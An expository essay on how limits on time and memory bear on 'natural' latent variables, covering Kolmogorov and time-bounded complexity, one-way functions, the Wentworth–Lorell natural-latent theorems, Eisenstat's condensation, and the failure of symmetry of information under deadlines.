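# How computational bounds change which abstractions count as natural in world models

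## Description length, latent variables and limits on computation

A world model is an internal model of the environment that a reasoner uses to predict what it will observe. Most world models contain latent variables, or latents, which are quantities that the model uses to explain observations but that the reasoner does not observe directly. For example, a doctor may explain a patient's fever, cough and rash by a single infection, which is a latent. Some theorems show that, under stated conditions, two reasoners who model the same data must arrive at equivalent latents. These theorems assume no limits on computation. Real reasoners have limited time and memory, and it is not obvious how much of the conclusion still holds for them.

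Suppose a weather station broadcasts a temperature reading every minute, encrypted under a 256-bit key, and two listeners, Alice and Bob, record the same million bits. Alice has unlimited computing time. She tries all 2^256 keys (about 10^77) and finds that one turns the stream into a plausible run of temperatures, with warm afternoons and cold nights, while every other key gives gibberish. Her world model now contains a temperature, a daily cycle and a key. Bob has only a laptop. If the cipher is good, nothing he can run in his lifetime distinguishes the stream from coin flips, so the best model he can find has no latent variables. This raises the question of whether Alice and Bob should have the same concepts.

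One possible answer is that Bob's model is simply worse, because the temperature is in the data whether or not he can find it. Another is that a concept isn't available to him from the data if he has no feasible way to reach it.

### What "natural" means

Two models can make exactly the same testable predictions and have quite different internal structures, a problem that *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) traces to the philosopher W. V. Quine. The choice of latents might then be only a convention. Statisticians have had the same worry about factor analysis, which explains correlations between test scores by a few hidden factors. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt's 1984 complaint that investigators name a factor and then treat it as a thing in its own right. For Everitt, "verbal ability" is shorthand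 for the observation that certain test scores are correlated.

Here, a latent variable is natural if the data lead different reasoners to it, whatever their conventions. John Wentworth uses the word this way in the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, where he calls abstractions natural if many different kinds of minds converge on roughly the same ones. His favourite evidence is how babies learn words. By his rough count, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples, so a learner with no prior preference among them would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled examples. Babies need one or two, so something must have narrowed the options before they heard the word "apple". The example doesn't show what narrowed them, because babies share a brain design as well as a world.

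Wentworth also grants that good performance alone does not guarantee that a system uses natural abstractions. A system could encrypt its inputs, decrypt its outputs and act optimally, while its internal states look like noise. When his interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked which class of agents should share the natural abstractions, Wentworth replied that the mathematics did not yet address this. He and Lorell later formalized the idea as the natural latent, a variable that accounts for everything several observables share and can be determined from any one of them, with no limit on how long determining it takes.

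### Entropy and the shortest program

Shannon entropy measures the unpredictability of a source. If a source X emits outcome x with probability P(x), its entropy H(X) is the average of log2(1/P(x)), and no code can transmit its outcomes in fewer than H(X) bits per outcome on average. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per flip, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has zero.

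Entropy is a property of the source, not of any single string. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that a fair coin is equally likely to produce 11111111 and 10011101, although only the first has an obvious pattern. The digits of pi have zero entropy because they are deterministic, even though they look irregular.

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a single string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer, one that can run any program, output x and halt. There is no limit on running time. Cosma Shalizi's notebook entry *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015) covers the simplest cases. A program can always quote x in full, so K(x) is never much greater than the length of x. A string of one repeated symbol needs only a short loop and a count, and a count of one million takes only 20 bits. The program for the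 first million digits of pi is nearly as short, since it needs only a formula for pi and the number of digits wanted.

Random coin flips, by contrast, usually can't be compressed much, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. The chance that some program saves c bits or more on a random string is below 2^-c, which for 20 bits is less than one in a million.

The choice of U shifts K by at most a constant, because any universal computer can run an emulator of any other. A worse problem is that no algorithm computes K. If one did, a program V could use it to go through all strings in order of length, compute K for each, and output the first string whose K exceeds V's own length. V would then have output a string that no program as short as V can output, which is a contradiction. The idealised reasoner for whom K is the right measure is therefore far more powerful than even Alice.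 Trying every key is a finite job, but no computer can find K(x) in general, however long it runs.

If a program can compute a source's probabilities, the average of K over the source's outcomes equals its entropy, up to a constant that depends on the source. So K extends Shannon's measure to individual objects. The conditional form, K(y|x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs y given x as input. If x is a million coin flips and y is the same flips with heads and tails swapped, K(y) is about a million bits, but K(y|x) is only the few bits needed to describe the swap. A chain rule called symmetry of information relates conditional and unconditional K.

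### The model as part of the description

A bare program length mixes regularities with accidents. A two-part description separates them: first state a model H, then state the data with the help of H. The minimum description length principle, a rule for choosing between models, picks the H that minimises

L(H) + log2(1/P(x|H)),

where L(H) is the number of bits that specify the model and the second term is the number that specify the data once the model is known.

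Writing out 10,000 flips of the coin that favours heads nine to one takes 10,000 bits. Stating the bias to the nearest hundredth takes seven bits, and describing the flips given that bias takes about 4,690 more. A model that listed every flip would take 10,000 bits itself and leave nothing more to describe. The model that states only the bias, which is a latent variable, therefore gives a shorter total description, at about 4,697 bits. Wentworth and Lorell use a similar coin, flipped in two batches of 1,000. Once the bias is known, the first batch provides no further information about the second.

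The model part is a candidate for "the concepts" because it holds what recurs and will help with the next batch, while the other part holds the particulars of this batch. Alice's model part contains the cipher, the key and the daily cycle, and her remainder is minute-to-minute weather. Bob's model part contains roughly the words "fair coin", and his remainder is the full million bits.

Description length does not fully determine the latent variables, because two models of equal length may contain different ones. Minimizing the total length also does not always determine how the description divides between the model and the data encoded with it. If any program can serve as a model, one can usually move the whole string into the model part with almost no increase in total length. Finzi and colleagues break ties by choosing the shortest model.

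### Programs with a deadline

The most direct way to account for computation in description length is to limit the program's running time. Time-bounded complexity, K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. Here t is usually a function of the length of x, so that longer strings get more time. *Resource bounded Kučera-Gács Theorems* (2026) takes this convention from the complexity theorist Michael Sipser. K^t(x) is never smaller than K(x), which has no time limit, and it never increases as t grows.

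Unlike Kolmogorov complexity K, its time-bounded version is computable. An algorithm can run every program no longer than the string itself (plus a constant) for t steps and keep the shortest one that outputs the string. But the number of programs doubles with each extra bit, so this search is infeasible for all but very short strings.

One can limit memory in the same way. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) defines a version of K with separate caps on time and space, and notes that it lacks K's universal properties. For time, this is because emulating one computer on another takes extra steps, so a program that finishes within the time limit on one may exceed it on the other.

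Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, has no deadline. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) contrasts it with K^t as a measure that weighs description length and running time together. Kt(x) is the smallest value of |p| + log2 t over all programs p that output x, where |p| is the program's length and t its running time. Doubling the running time adds one bit. Suppose that a certain million-bit string has just three programs worth considering:

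| Program | Length in bits | Steps | Length plus log of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact but slow | 200 | 2^80 | 280 |
| Longer but quick | 5,000 | 2^30 | 5,030 |
| Quotes the string | 1,000,000 | 2^20 | 1,000,020 |

In this example, the shortest program that outputs the string is 200 bits long, so K is 200. The same program gives a Kt of 280, because Kt adds only the logarithm of the running time, but at a billion steps a second it would run for about 38 million years. With a deadline of 2^40 steps, about eighteen minutes at that speed, K^t is the length of the shortest program that finishes in time, which is 5,000 bits. Kt can therefore be low even when a description would take too long for any limited reasoner to unpack.

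Kt adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length because the sum measures, on a logarithmic scale, how long a blind search for x would take. Levin's search method runs all programs in parallel and gives the shorter ones more time. It reaches a program p that needs t steps after roughly 2^|p| × t steps in all, and the logarithm of that product is |p| + log2 t. A randomised version, rKt, also gives the program random bits.

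### Functions that are hard to undo

Bob has trouble with the cipher because some operations are much easier to do than to undo. A computer can multiply two 135-digit primes in a tiny fraction of a second, but recovering them from the product takes far longer. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives the two prime factors of a 270-digit challenge number, which anyone can check with one multiplication. He found them in September 2026 with the AI model Claude. The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computation, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*.

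A one-way function is an extreme case of this gap. It is a function f that an algorithm can compute in polynomial time, the usual formal definition of "quick". Polynomial time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. But given f(x) for a random x, every quick algorithm, even a randomized one, has only a negligible chance of finding x or any other input that f maps to the same value. A negligible chance shrinks faster than one over any power of the input's length.

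Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would show that P differs from NP, and Lance Fortnow's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) still listed that problem as unsolved in November 2026. An algorithm found by AI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. With n variables, the algorithm takes roughly 2^(n log log n/√(log n)) time, according to Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). That is still far slower than polynomial time, so the result does not rule out one-way functions.

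On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the schemes. Steven Bellovin, in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), infers from the US government's advice that some elliptic curves are weaker than people thought but that factoring is not. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that lattice problems, another family of candidates, face a new quantum attack on their structured variety but no better attack by ordinary computers.

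None of this affects the definition, which needs only one function that works. Levin constructed a specific function that is one-way if any function is. The two companies write in the announcement that the weaknesses "have always existed". Likewise, whether a stream is random to quick observers like Bob depends on which quick algorithms exist, so a stream that everyone takes for noise may hold a pattern that a laptop could find.

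### A simple string that looks random

A pseudorandom generator is a quick program G that stretches a short random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits that no quick test can distinguish from n coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. Equivalently, no quick program can use the earlier bits of the string to guess the next one noticeably better than chance. Such generators exist if and only if one-way functions exist. Programmers use candidate generators every day. For example, the numerical library JAX produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key, as Finzi and colleagues describe.

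Let G be a pseudorandom generator that turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The output's Kolmogorov complexity K is at most 256 bits plus the length of G, perhaps a few thousand bits in all, but to a fast observer without the seed it looks like a million bits of noise. Finzi and colleagues prove a precise version of this. They consider the fast model that gives the shortest two-part description of the output, averaged over seeds. The length of that model, which they call epiplexity, is nearly constant, and encoding an n-bit output with the model still takes nearly n bits. A fast observer can therefore do little better than treat the output as coin flips and record every bit.

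K^t does not capture any of this. G runs quickly, so the seed and G make a short program that runs within the time limit, and K^t of the output is about as small as K. The two results are compatible because the observer's model must be fixed before the seed is drawn, whereas the shortest program for a particular string can contain that string's seed, and K^t does not limit the time needed to find that program.

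Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, prove that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is "mildly hard on average": every quick algorithm gets it wrong on at least a small, inverse-polynomial fraction of strings. One direction of the proof uses a function that takes a program and its length, runs the program for t steps, and returns the length and the output. This function is easy to compute, but inverting it means finding a program of a given length that produces a given string. Anyone who can do that can find K^t by trying the smallest lengths first. In the other direction, a quick method for computing K^t would distinguish every generator's output from random strings, since random strings almost always have high K^t and generated ones have low K^t. A method that works only on most strings might still fail on the generated ones, which are rare, so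 Liu and Pass build a special generator to rule this out. *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024) proves a companion result for K without a time bound: one-way functions exist exactly if some quickly generated kind of data is hard, on average, to compress almost optimally. If one-way functions exist, the chain rule, or symmetry of information, also fails for time-bounded complexity, a result that *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) credits to Longpré and Mocas.

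The encrypted weather has a short description that Bob's laptop could run in seconds. It consists of the cipher, the key and a compressed list of temperatures. If Alice sent him the key, he could adopt her whole model, including temperature and the daily cycle, and predict as well as she does. Without the key, he has no feasible way to find this description from the data.

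## When two unlimited reasoners must share a latent variable

Suppose Bob also gets unlimited computing time. He finds the key to the weather broadcast, and he and Alice now make the same predictions about it. They could still explain the data with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses.

They assume that Alice and Bob divide the data into the same observables, X1 and X2 (say, Monday's readings and Tuesday's), and assign the same probabilities to them. They also assume that each reasoner's latent fully explains how the two observables are related.

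### Mediation and redundancy

A latent Λ mediates between X1 and X2 if they are independent given Λ:

P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × P(X2 | Λ).

Someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about X2 from X1. A latent is redundant if each observable determines it alone, so that Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2. A natural latent meets both conditions.

The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, where the observables are two well-separated chunks of the gas. Measuring either chunk gives the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk provide almost no further information about those in the other.

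Each condition is easy to meet alone. X1 itself always mediates, because once X1 is known, X2 can add nothing about it. A constant is always redundant, because anyone can state it without looking at the data. A mediator must contain everything the observables share, while a redundant latent can contain only what each observable reveals on its own.

In practice the conditions hold only approximately, and we can measure the errors in bits. The mediation error is the conditional mutual information I(X1;X2|Λ), the average number of bits X1 and X2 still share given Λ. The redundancy errors are the conditional entropies H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2), which measure how uncertain Λ remains when only X1 or only X2 is known.

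### Why the latents must agree

The central theorem is that any latent that mediates determines any latent that is redundant. Let Λ mediate and let Λ' be redundant, and fix a value of Λ. X1 and X2 are now independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are independent too. But f1(X1) and f2(X2) are always equal, since both are Λ'. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither of them varies, just as two independent dice can always match only if each shows the same number on every face. Once Λ is fixed, therefore, Λ' is fixed as well. When the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up:

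H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ'|X1) + H(Λ'|X2).

If Alice and Bob each have a natural latent, the theorem applies in both directions, so each latent determines the other. The two need not be identical. For example, Alice may use Celsius and Bob Fahrenheit.

Wentworth and Lorell's coin, flipped in two batches of 1,000, shows how small the errors can be. Its bias, uniform between 0 and 1, mediates exactly between the batches. The first batch's majority is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same majority. The exceptions occur when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, and on average the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The theorem then implies that the bias determines that majority to within 0.058 bits.

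No weaker condition would guarantee that Alice's latent is a function of whatever latent Bob uses. Bob could use X1 itself, since it mediates, or X2 for the same reason. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X1 and also a function of X2, which is the redundancy condition.

### Latents that contain noise

A thousand flips determine only the first few binary digits of the coin's bias and leave the rest random, so H(Λ|X1) is large and the bias is not strictly redundant. Wentworth and Lorell therefore also use a looser condition, which requires only that X2 adds no information about Λ once X1 is known, and vice versa. They call a latent that mediates a stochastic natural latent if it meets this looser condition, and a deterministic one if it meets the strict condition.

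A stochastic natural latent can carry any amount of irrelevant noise, because a valid latent still satisfies the looser condition after a string of private coin flips is appended to it. This suggests that removing the noise should always leave a deterministic natural latent. A commenter on *$500 Bounty Problem* (2025), which offered money for a proof, describes a latent whose first bit carries nearly all the useful information and whose later bits are largely random, so keeping only the first bit loses little.

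The general claim is easy to prove when the conditions hold exactly, but the approximate case has been much harder. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but withdrew it after Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step.

A year later, *Redux* (2026) gave a new proof, developed with large language models and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It shows that, for some constant C, any two observables with finitely many values have a deterministic latent whose three errors add up to at most C times the total error of the best stochastic one. The first version had C = 1,771. Contributors have since cut this to 96, and one of them showed that no constant below 1.948 can work.

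The size of C matters in practice. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, a constant of 1,771 guarantees only a deterministic latent with an error below 17.7 bits, which may be more information than the observables contain. A constant of 96 guarantees an error below one bit. The withdrawn proof would have given 9, and numerical searches suggest that the true value is about 2.

The theorem bounds the sum of the errors, and a stricter version that also required the mediation to get no worse would be false. Suppose X1 is a fair coin flip and X2 is a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. A latent that reveals X1 one time in a hundred and is otherwise blank mediates very slightly better than no latent, and its redundancy error is only 0.0047 bits. Any deterministic latent that mediates better than no latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits. Removing the noise without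 worsening the mediation can therefore increase the redundancy error a hundredfold.

The guarantee about Alice and Bob uses the strict condition, so it doesn't depend on any of this. The link between the two definitions is useful because stochastic natural latents are easier to look for in data. One searches for three variables that each mediate between the other two.

### Two reasoners in a bar

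The theorem has a counterpart for individual strings, with Kolmogorov complexity in place of entropy. In an example that illustrates its purpose, a customer and a bartender are both Solomonoff inductors, idealised reasoners that consider every program as an explanation of their data and give more weight to shorter ones. The customer points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those". The bartender pours another, which is what the customer expected.

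Description length alone doesn't explain why a single gesture was enough. The bartender might sort drinks by alcohol content while the customer sorts them by colour, and a request for a blue drink could then produce a pink one of the same strength.

Let x1 and x2 be strings that record two drinks in full detail. A string Λ mediates if

K(Λ) + K(x1|Λ) + K(x2|Λ) ≈ K(x1, x2).

That is, stating Λ first and then each drink separately is about as short as any description of the pair. Λ is redundant if, for each of the two strings,

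K(Λ) + K(xi|Λ) ≈ K(xi),

so that starting with Λ wastes nothing even for someone who wants to describe only one drink. By symmetry of information, the redundancy condition amounts to K(Λ|xi) ≈ 0, which means that a short program can find Λ in either string. The sign ≈ allows an error of a few bits plus terms that grow with the logarithm of the complexities.

If Λ mediates and Λ' is redundant, then K(Λ'|Λ) is small, at most a constant times the sum of the two errors and log K(x1, x2). So if the customer and the bartender each find a natural latent, short programs compute each latent from the other.

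For example, let x1 = (d, r1) and x2 = (d, r2), where d is 100 random bits and r1 and r2 are 900 random bits each. Here d could be the recipe, and r1 and r2 the bubbles and reflections in two particular glasses. Each string has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, and the pair has about 1,900 because d needs to be described only once. The table shows how many bits it takes to describe the strings using each of three candidate latents, ignoring logarithmic terms.

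| Candidate latent | Both strings | x1 alone | x2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 100 + 900 + 900 = 1,900 | 100 + 900 = 1,000 | 100 + 900 = 1,000 |
| First 50 bits of d | 50 + 950 + 950 = 1,950 | 50 + 950 = 1,000 | 50 + 950 = 1,000 |
| d and 50 bits of r1 | 150 + 850 + 900 = 1,900 | 150 + 850 = 1,000 | 150 + 900 = 1,050 |
| Shortest possible | 1,900 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Only d matches the shortest possible description in every column. Half of d is redundant but fails to mediate, because x1 and x2 still share the other half. Adding part of r1 to d keeps the mediation but loses the redundancy, because x2 contains no information about r1. Flipping every bit of d gives a string that works equally well, and a program of a few bits converts one into the other.

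A real bar has several kinds of drink. Suppose the two inductors have seen eight glasses and find one latent that is natural over glasses 1, 2, 5 and 7, another over 3 and 4, and a third over 6 and 8, with nothing shared between the groups. Any other inductor looking for such groups must find the same ones, since two glasses belong together exactly when they share information. By the theorem, the latents within each group are then equivalent. The bartender can pour a new drink by combining the right latent with fresh random detail, and the customer will recognise it.

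This story assumes that both inductors have seen the same glasses, divided the scene into the same objects, and started with the same background knowledge. It also assumes that the drinks fall into such tidy groups, which nothing guarantees.

### Shared information that no latent can hold

Two strings can share many bits yet have no natural latent. The usual example comes from geometry over a finite field, which is a finite set of numbers with its own addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In a field with 2^n elements, one string describes a random line y = ax + b, and the other describes a random point (x, y) on that line.

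The line takes 2n bits, n for a and n for b. The point also takes 2n bits. But given the line, x determines y, so the point needs only n more bits and the pair takes 3n. The point and the line therefore share 2n + 2n − 3n = n bits. With n = 100 they share 100 bits, as x1 and x2 do.

In the drinks example, those 100 bits were the string d, but here there is no such string. A redundant latent would have to assign each line the same value as every point on it. Any two points with different x lie on a common line, so they would have the same value. Two points with the same x each share a line with any point at a different x, so they would have the same value too. The latent would therefore be constant and hold no information.

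A separate counting argument shows that even an approximate latent can't capture most of the n bits. Suppose short programs could find the same k-bit string from nearly every point and from a line through it. The string would sort the points and lines into 2^k classes, each with about 2^(2n−k) points and as many lines. Each class would have to contain about 2^(3n−k) matching pairs of a point and a line through it. But two points have at most one line in common, which limits each class to roughly 2^(3n−1.5k) matching pairs. This is too few unless k is close to zero.

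The Gács–Körner common information of two sources is the amount of information that one can extract from either source alone. It never exceeds the mutual information. For the point and the line, the mutual information is n bits, but the common information is almost zero.

Alice could take the line as her latent, and Bob could take the point. Both choices mediate, and both give a shortest description of the data. Yet with n = 100, someone who knows Alice's latent needs another 100 bits to obtain Bob's. Unlimited computing time can't supply those bits, because Alice's latent doesn't contain them.

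Wentworth and Lorell say that a natural latent does not always exist. An exact one exists only if some constraint f1(X1) = f2(X2) always holds and the observables are independent given that shared value. They expect interesting cases to be approximate, and suggest looking for systems that preserve some features over a long period and randomise everything else. The preserved features are then approximately a natural latent between the system's initial and final states.

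### Condensation

Even when objects clearly have something in common, a single natural latent may not capture that some of them share more than others. Two sisters, for example, share more than two strangers do. If Λ contains only what all people share, it fails to mediate between the sisters. If it also describes their family, one can't recover it from a stranger.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation allows for several latents, each about a particular group of observables. Ordinary compression makes the whole description as short as possible, which may produce an unreadable block. Condensation instead "sorts information into discrete droplets" (*Condensation and Relevance*), so that answering a typical question requires only a small part of the description.

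One can picture an information desk with a shelf of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A guest asks one or more questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to minimize the total amount of text fetched. If questions about fluid mechanics and population growth both require differential equations, it helps to put the equations in their own notebook with both tags. When a guest asks about both subjects, the clerk then fetches one copy of the equations instead of two.

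The strings x1 and x2 show how this works. Let the questions be "What is x1?" and "What is x2?".

- With d in a notebook tagged for both questions, and r1 and r2 in notebooks of their own, either question costs 1,000 bits and the two together cost 1,900. These are the lowest possible costs.
- With x1 in one notebook and x2 in another, each question still costs 1,000 bits, but a guest who asks both costs 2,000, because the clerk fetches d twice.
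- With everything in a single notebook, a guest who asks only about x1 costs 1,900 bits, 900 more than necessary.

In the probabilistic version, each latent contributes to a set of observables, and the latents that contribute to an observable must together determine it. The score for a set of observables is the sum of the conditional entropies of all latents that contribute to at least one of them. Each latent's entropy is conditioned on the latents that contribute to all the same observables and at least one more. This score can't be lower than the joint entropy of the observables in the set. When the two are equal for every set, Eisenstat calls the condensation perfect.

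His agreement theorem compares two perfect condensations of the same observables. For any group of observables, all of Alice's latents that contribute to the whole group together determine all of Bob's that do, and vice versa. Alice and Bob may divide the information differently between a general notebook and a more specific one, but the combined contents are the same.

No perfect condensation exists for the point and the line. If the notebooks contain the point and the line separately, a guest who asks about both must read 400 bits instead of 300 (with n = 100). If the line goes into a shared notebook and the position along it into another, a guest who asks only about the point must read 300 bits instead of 200.

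Results from 2026 show that natural latents are a special case of condensations. Given a natural latent, one can build a condensation by putting the latent in the notebook with every tag and giving each observable its own notebook. Conversely, one can start from a condensation and collect all the latents that contribute to more than one observable. This collection mediates between the observables, and one can still recover it after dropping any one of them. One can recover it from a single observable only if almost all of the shared information is in the notebook with every tag, which is true for d but not for a family of sisters.

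Perfect condensation is rare, since each observable must by itself reveal every latent that contributes to it. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat proposes a looser standard, under which recovering a latent may take many observations. His example is a collection of dice with unknown biases, where each observation is the sum from rolling two of them. One can learn very little about either die from a single sum, but can work out the bias of each from enough sums. If no two dice contribute to nearly the same observations, he expects the latents of any two such condensations to match one to one.

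He also describes a case in which they don't match. His example is a random walk, a sequence of positions in which each step goes up or down at random. Alice summarises it by its position halfway through, then by its position in the middle of each half, and so on. Bob does the same but at slightly different times. Both sets of positions are reasonable latents, but none of Alice's corresponds to a single one of Bob's. A few of Bob's positions together give a good estimate of each of Alice's. Eisenstat asks whether this looser relation is the best possible in such systems.

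The version of condensation for strings has a further difficulty, which *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* illustrates with a random string that is 70% ones. Ideally, a shared notebook would state the 70% and each bit would have its own notebook. The best compression needs about 0.88 bits for each bit of the string, or about 881 bits for a string of 1,000. But a notebook can't hold a fraction of a bit, so a thousand separate notebooks take at least 1,000 bits.

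### Where computation is free

All of these theorems conclude that one latent determines another. For probabilities, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* spells out that this means the conditional entropy is approximately zero. A function from one latent to the other must therefore exist. For strings, a short program must compute one latent from the other. The function and the program may both take any length of time to run.

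Suppose f is a one-way function that gives every 100-bit string a different 100-bit output. Alice's latent for x1 and x2 is d, and Bob's is f(d). Both are natural latents by the definition above. Alice can compute Bob's latent from hers almost instantly. A short program can also compute hers from his by trying 100-bit strings until it finds the one that f maps to f(d). The two latents are equivalent under the theorem, even though this search could take 40 trillion years at a billion attempts a second.

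Some conversions in the string theorem are even slower. For example, one can recover a shortest program from its output by running all programs of the right length in parallel until one halts with that output, but no computable formula gives the running time in advance.

The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions also depends on computing power. When Bob had only a laptop, he and Alice assigned very different probabilities to the next bit of the encrypted broadcast they both saw, so the theorem about their latents does not apply in that case.

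Even the example of the gas depends on what the observer can compute. Suppose one side of the gas began hot and the other cold, and the gas has since settled to an even temperature. The laws of motion are deterministic, so the molecules can only be in arrangements that trace back to that uneven start. An unlimited reasoner could use this to infer something about one half of the gas from the exact state of the other, so temperature alone would not fully mediate between the halves for that reasoner. It nearly does for people because they can't follow the motion of every molecule.

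Condensation counts only the amount of text that the clerk fetches, not any thinking the clerk does afterwards. If the shared notebook contained f(d) instead of d, it would still be 100 bits long and every question's score would stay the same, even though the clerk would need up to 40 trillion years to answer.

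## Symmetry of information and its failure under time limits

The theorem about latent strings relies on symmetry of information, the chain rule for Kolmogorov complexity. For any two strings x and y of n bits,

K(x) + K(y|x) ≈ K(x,y) ≈ K(y) + K(x|y),

where the sign ≈ allows an error of at most a constant times log n. Describing two strings together costs about as much as describing either one first and then the other with its help. It follows that K(y) − K(y|x), the number of bits that x saves someone who has to describe y, equals K(x) − K(x|y), the number that y saves on x. In the example of the two drinks, either string saves 100 bits on the other.

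Kolmogorov and Levin independently proved symmetry of information, and by 1967 Kolmogorov was suggesting time-limited versions of it as a research topic. *Failure of Symmetry of Information for Randomized Computations* (Hu, Manor and Oliveira, 2026) cites Levin's recollection that Kolmogorov saw symmetry of information as a possible test case for showing that some tasks require exhaustive search.

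### A proof by counting

The easy half of the rule is that K(x,y) is at most K(x) + K(y|x) + O(log n). Running the shortest program for x, then the shortest program that turns x into y, produces both strings, and marking where the first program ends takes about log n extra bits.

The other half is that no joint description is much shorter than that. Lee and Romashchenko (2005) set out the original counting argument in *Resource Bounded Symmetry of Information Revisited*. Let m = K(x,y), and call a string a partner of x if it and x together have complexity at most m, so y is a partner of x. Suppose x has about 2^k partners.

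Someone who knows x and m can find these partners by running every program of up to m bits in parallel and noting each partner of x as it appears. To pick out y, it is enough to give its position in the list, which takes about k bits. Stating m takes another log n or so. Therefore

K(y|x) ≤ k + O(log n).

Now consider how many strings have as many partners as x. There are fewer than 2^(m+1) programs of up to m bits, so there are fewer than 2^(m+1) pairs to share out, and at most 2^(m−k+1) strings can have 2^k partners each. Someone who knows m and k can run the same search and list each string when its count of partners reaches 2^k. The position of x in that list takes at most m − k + 1 bits, so

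K(x) ≤ m − k + O(log n).

Adding the two inequalities cancels k and gives the missing half, K(x) + K(y|x) ≤ K(x,y) + O(log n). In the drinks example, m is 1,900, x1 has about 2^900 partners, and about 2^1000 strings have that many.

Both lists come from running every program of up to m bits. For the drinks, that means nearly 2^1901 programs, some of which never halt. This is allowed for K because K puts no limit on running time. The search doesn't have to finish, since it can stop at the stated position.

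Under a deadline, the programs that do the searching must finish in time too. If the program for the pair has t steps, the search takes roughly 2^m × t. An exponential deadline leaves enough time for this, and Lee and Romashchenko note that the proof works unchanged for exponential time. The proof fails for polynomial time because the deadline is too short for the search. This doesn't show that the rule is false, since a different proof might avoid the search.

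K^t(x,y) is at most about K^t(x) + K^t(y|x), as long as the time limit on the left is long enough to run both programs in turn. The reverse inequality can fail, but by no more than a factor of two. A program that prints both x and y can be changed to print only one of them, so K^t(x) and K^t(y|x) are each at most about K^t(x,y), and their sum is at most about twice that. Lee and Romashchenko ask whether anyone can prove a factor smaller than two.

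### Limits on memory

Exhaustive search takes a lot of time but little memory, because it can reuse the same memory for each program. The rule therefore holds when the limit is on memory. *Space-bounded online Kolmogorov complexity is additive* (Bauwens and Marchenko, 2025) gives the best known form of it. If the shortest program for the pair uses s bits of memory, then programs for x alone and for y given x need only s bits plus a constant times the length of the two strings, and the error in the rule is logarithmic.

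An older proof needed about twice the memory. The search has to skip programs that run forever, and checking whether a program with s bits of memory will halt seems to take another s bits. The newer proof uses Sipser's trick of searching backwards from a halted state through the states that lead to it.

Bauwens and Marchenko then consider prediction with side information, such as forecasting whether a share price will rise or fall as economic indicators come in. The data form a string whose odd bits are the indicators and whose even bits are the price movements. The even complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs each even bit when given the odd bits before it. The odd complexity is the same with the roles exchanged. The chain rule suggests that the two should add up to the complexity of the whole string.

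Without limits on the programs, a string's odd and even complexities can add up to more than its Kolmogorov complexity. For every n, there is an n-bit string for which the excess is about 0.415n bits (the constant is log2(4/3)), or 415,000 bits for a million-bit string. With a memory limit s, however, Bauwens and Marchenko prove that the excess is at most a constant times log s + log n, if each of the two programs gets about 6n extra bits of memory.

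The difference arises because complexity under a memory limit is computable. At each step, a program can take the low-complexity strings that begin with the bits so far, compute the share that continue with a 0, and use that share as its prediction. No program can compute these shares for K. The rule is therefore true for limited reasoners even though it is false for unlimited ones. The guarantee weakens as the memory limit s rises, because the error includes a log s term. Without that term, the result would also hold for unlimited memory, where it is false.

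### Two primes and their product

Symmetry of information can fail under a time limit, as multiplication shows. Let N be the product of two random 2,048-bit primes, p and q. The table compares description lengths without a time limit and with a limit of 2^40 steps, assuming that no method can factor more than a tiny share of such products in under 2^140 steps.

| What the program must output | No time limit | Deadline of 2^40 steps |
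|---|---|---|
| p, q and N together | about 4,080 bits | about 4,080 bits |
| N alone | about 4,080 bits | about 4,080 bits |
| N, given p and q | a few bits | a few bits |
| p and q, given N | a few bits | at least about 100 bits |

Without a deadline, N gives essentially the same information as its prime factors, since a short program can find them by trying every possible divisor. With the deadline, the best way to describe N is still to state its factors and multiply them. Only the last entry changes.

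The figure of 100 bits comes from the time a brute-force search would take. If a program of b bits could turn N into p and q within 2^40 steps, anyone could factor N by running every program of up to b bits for 2^40 steps, which would take about 2^(b+41) steps in total. If factoring N takes at least 2^140 steps, b must be about 100 or more.

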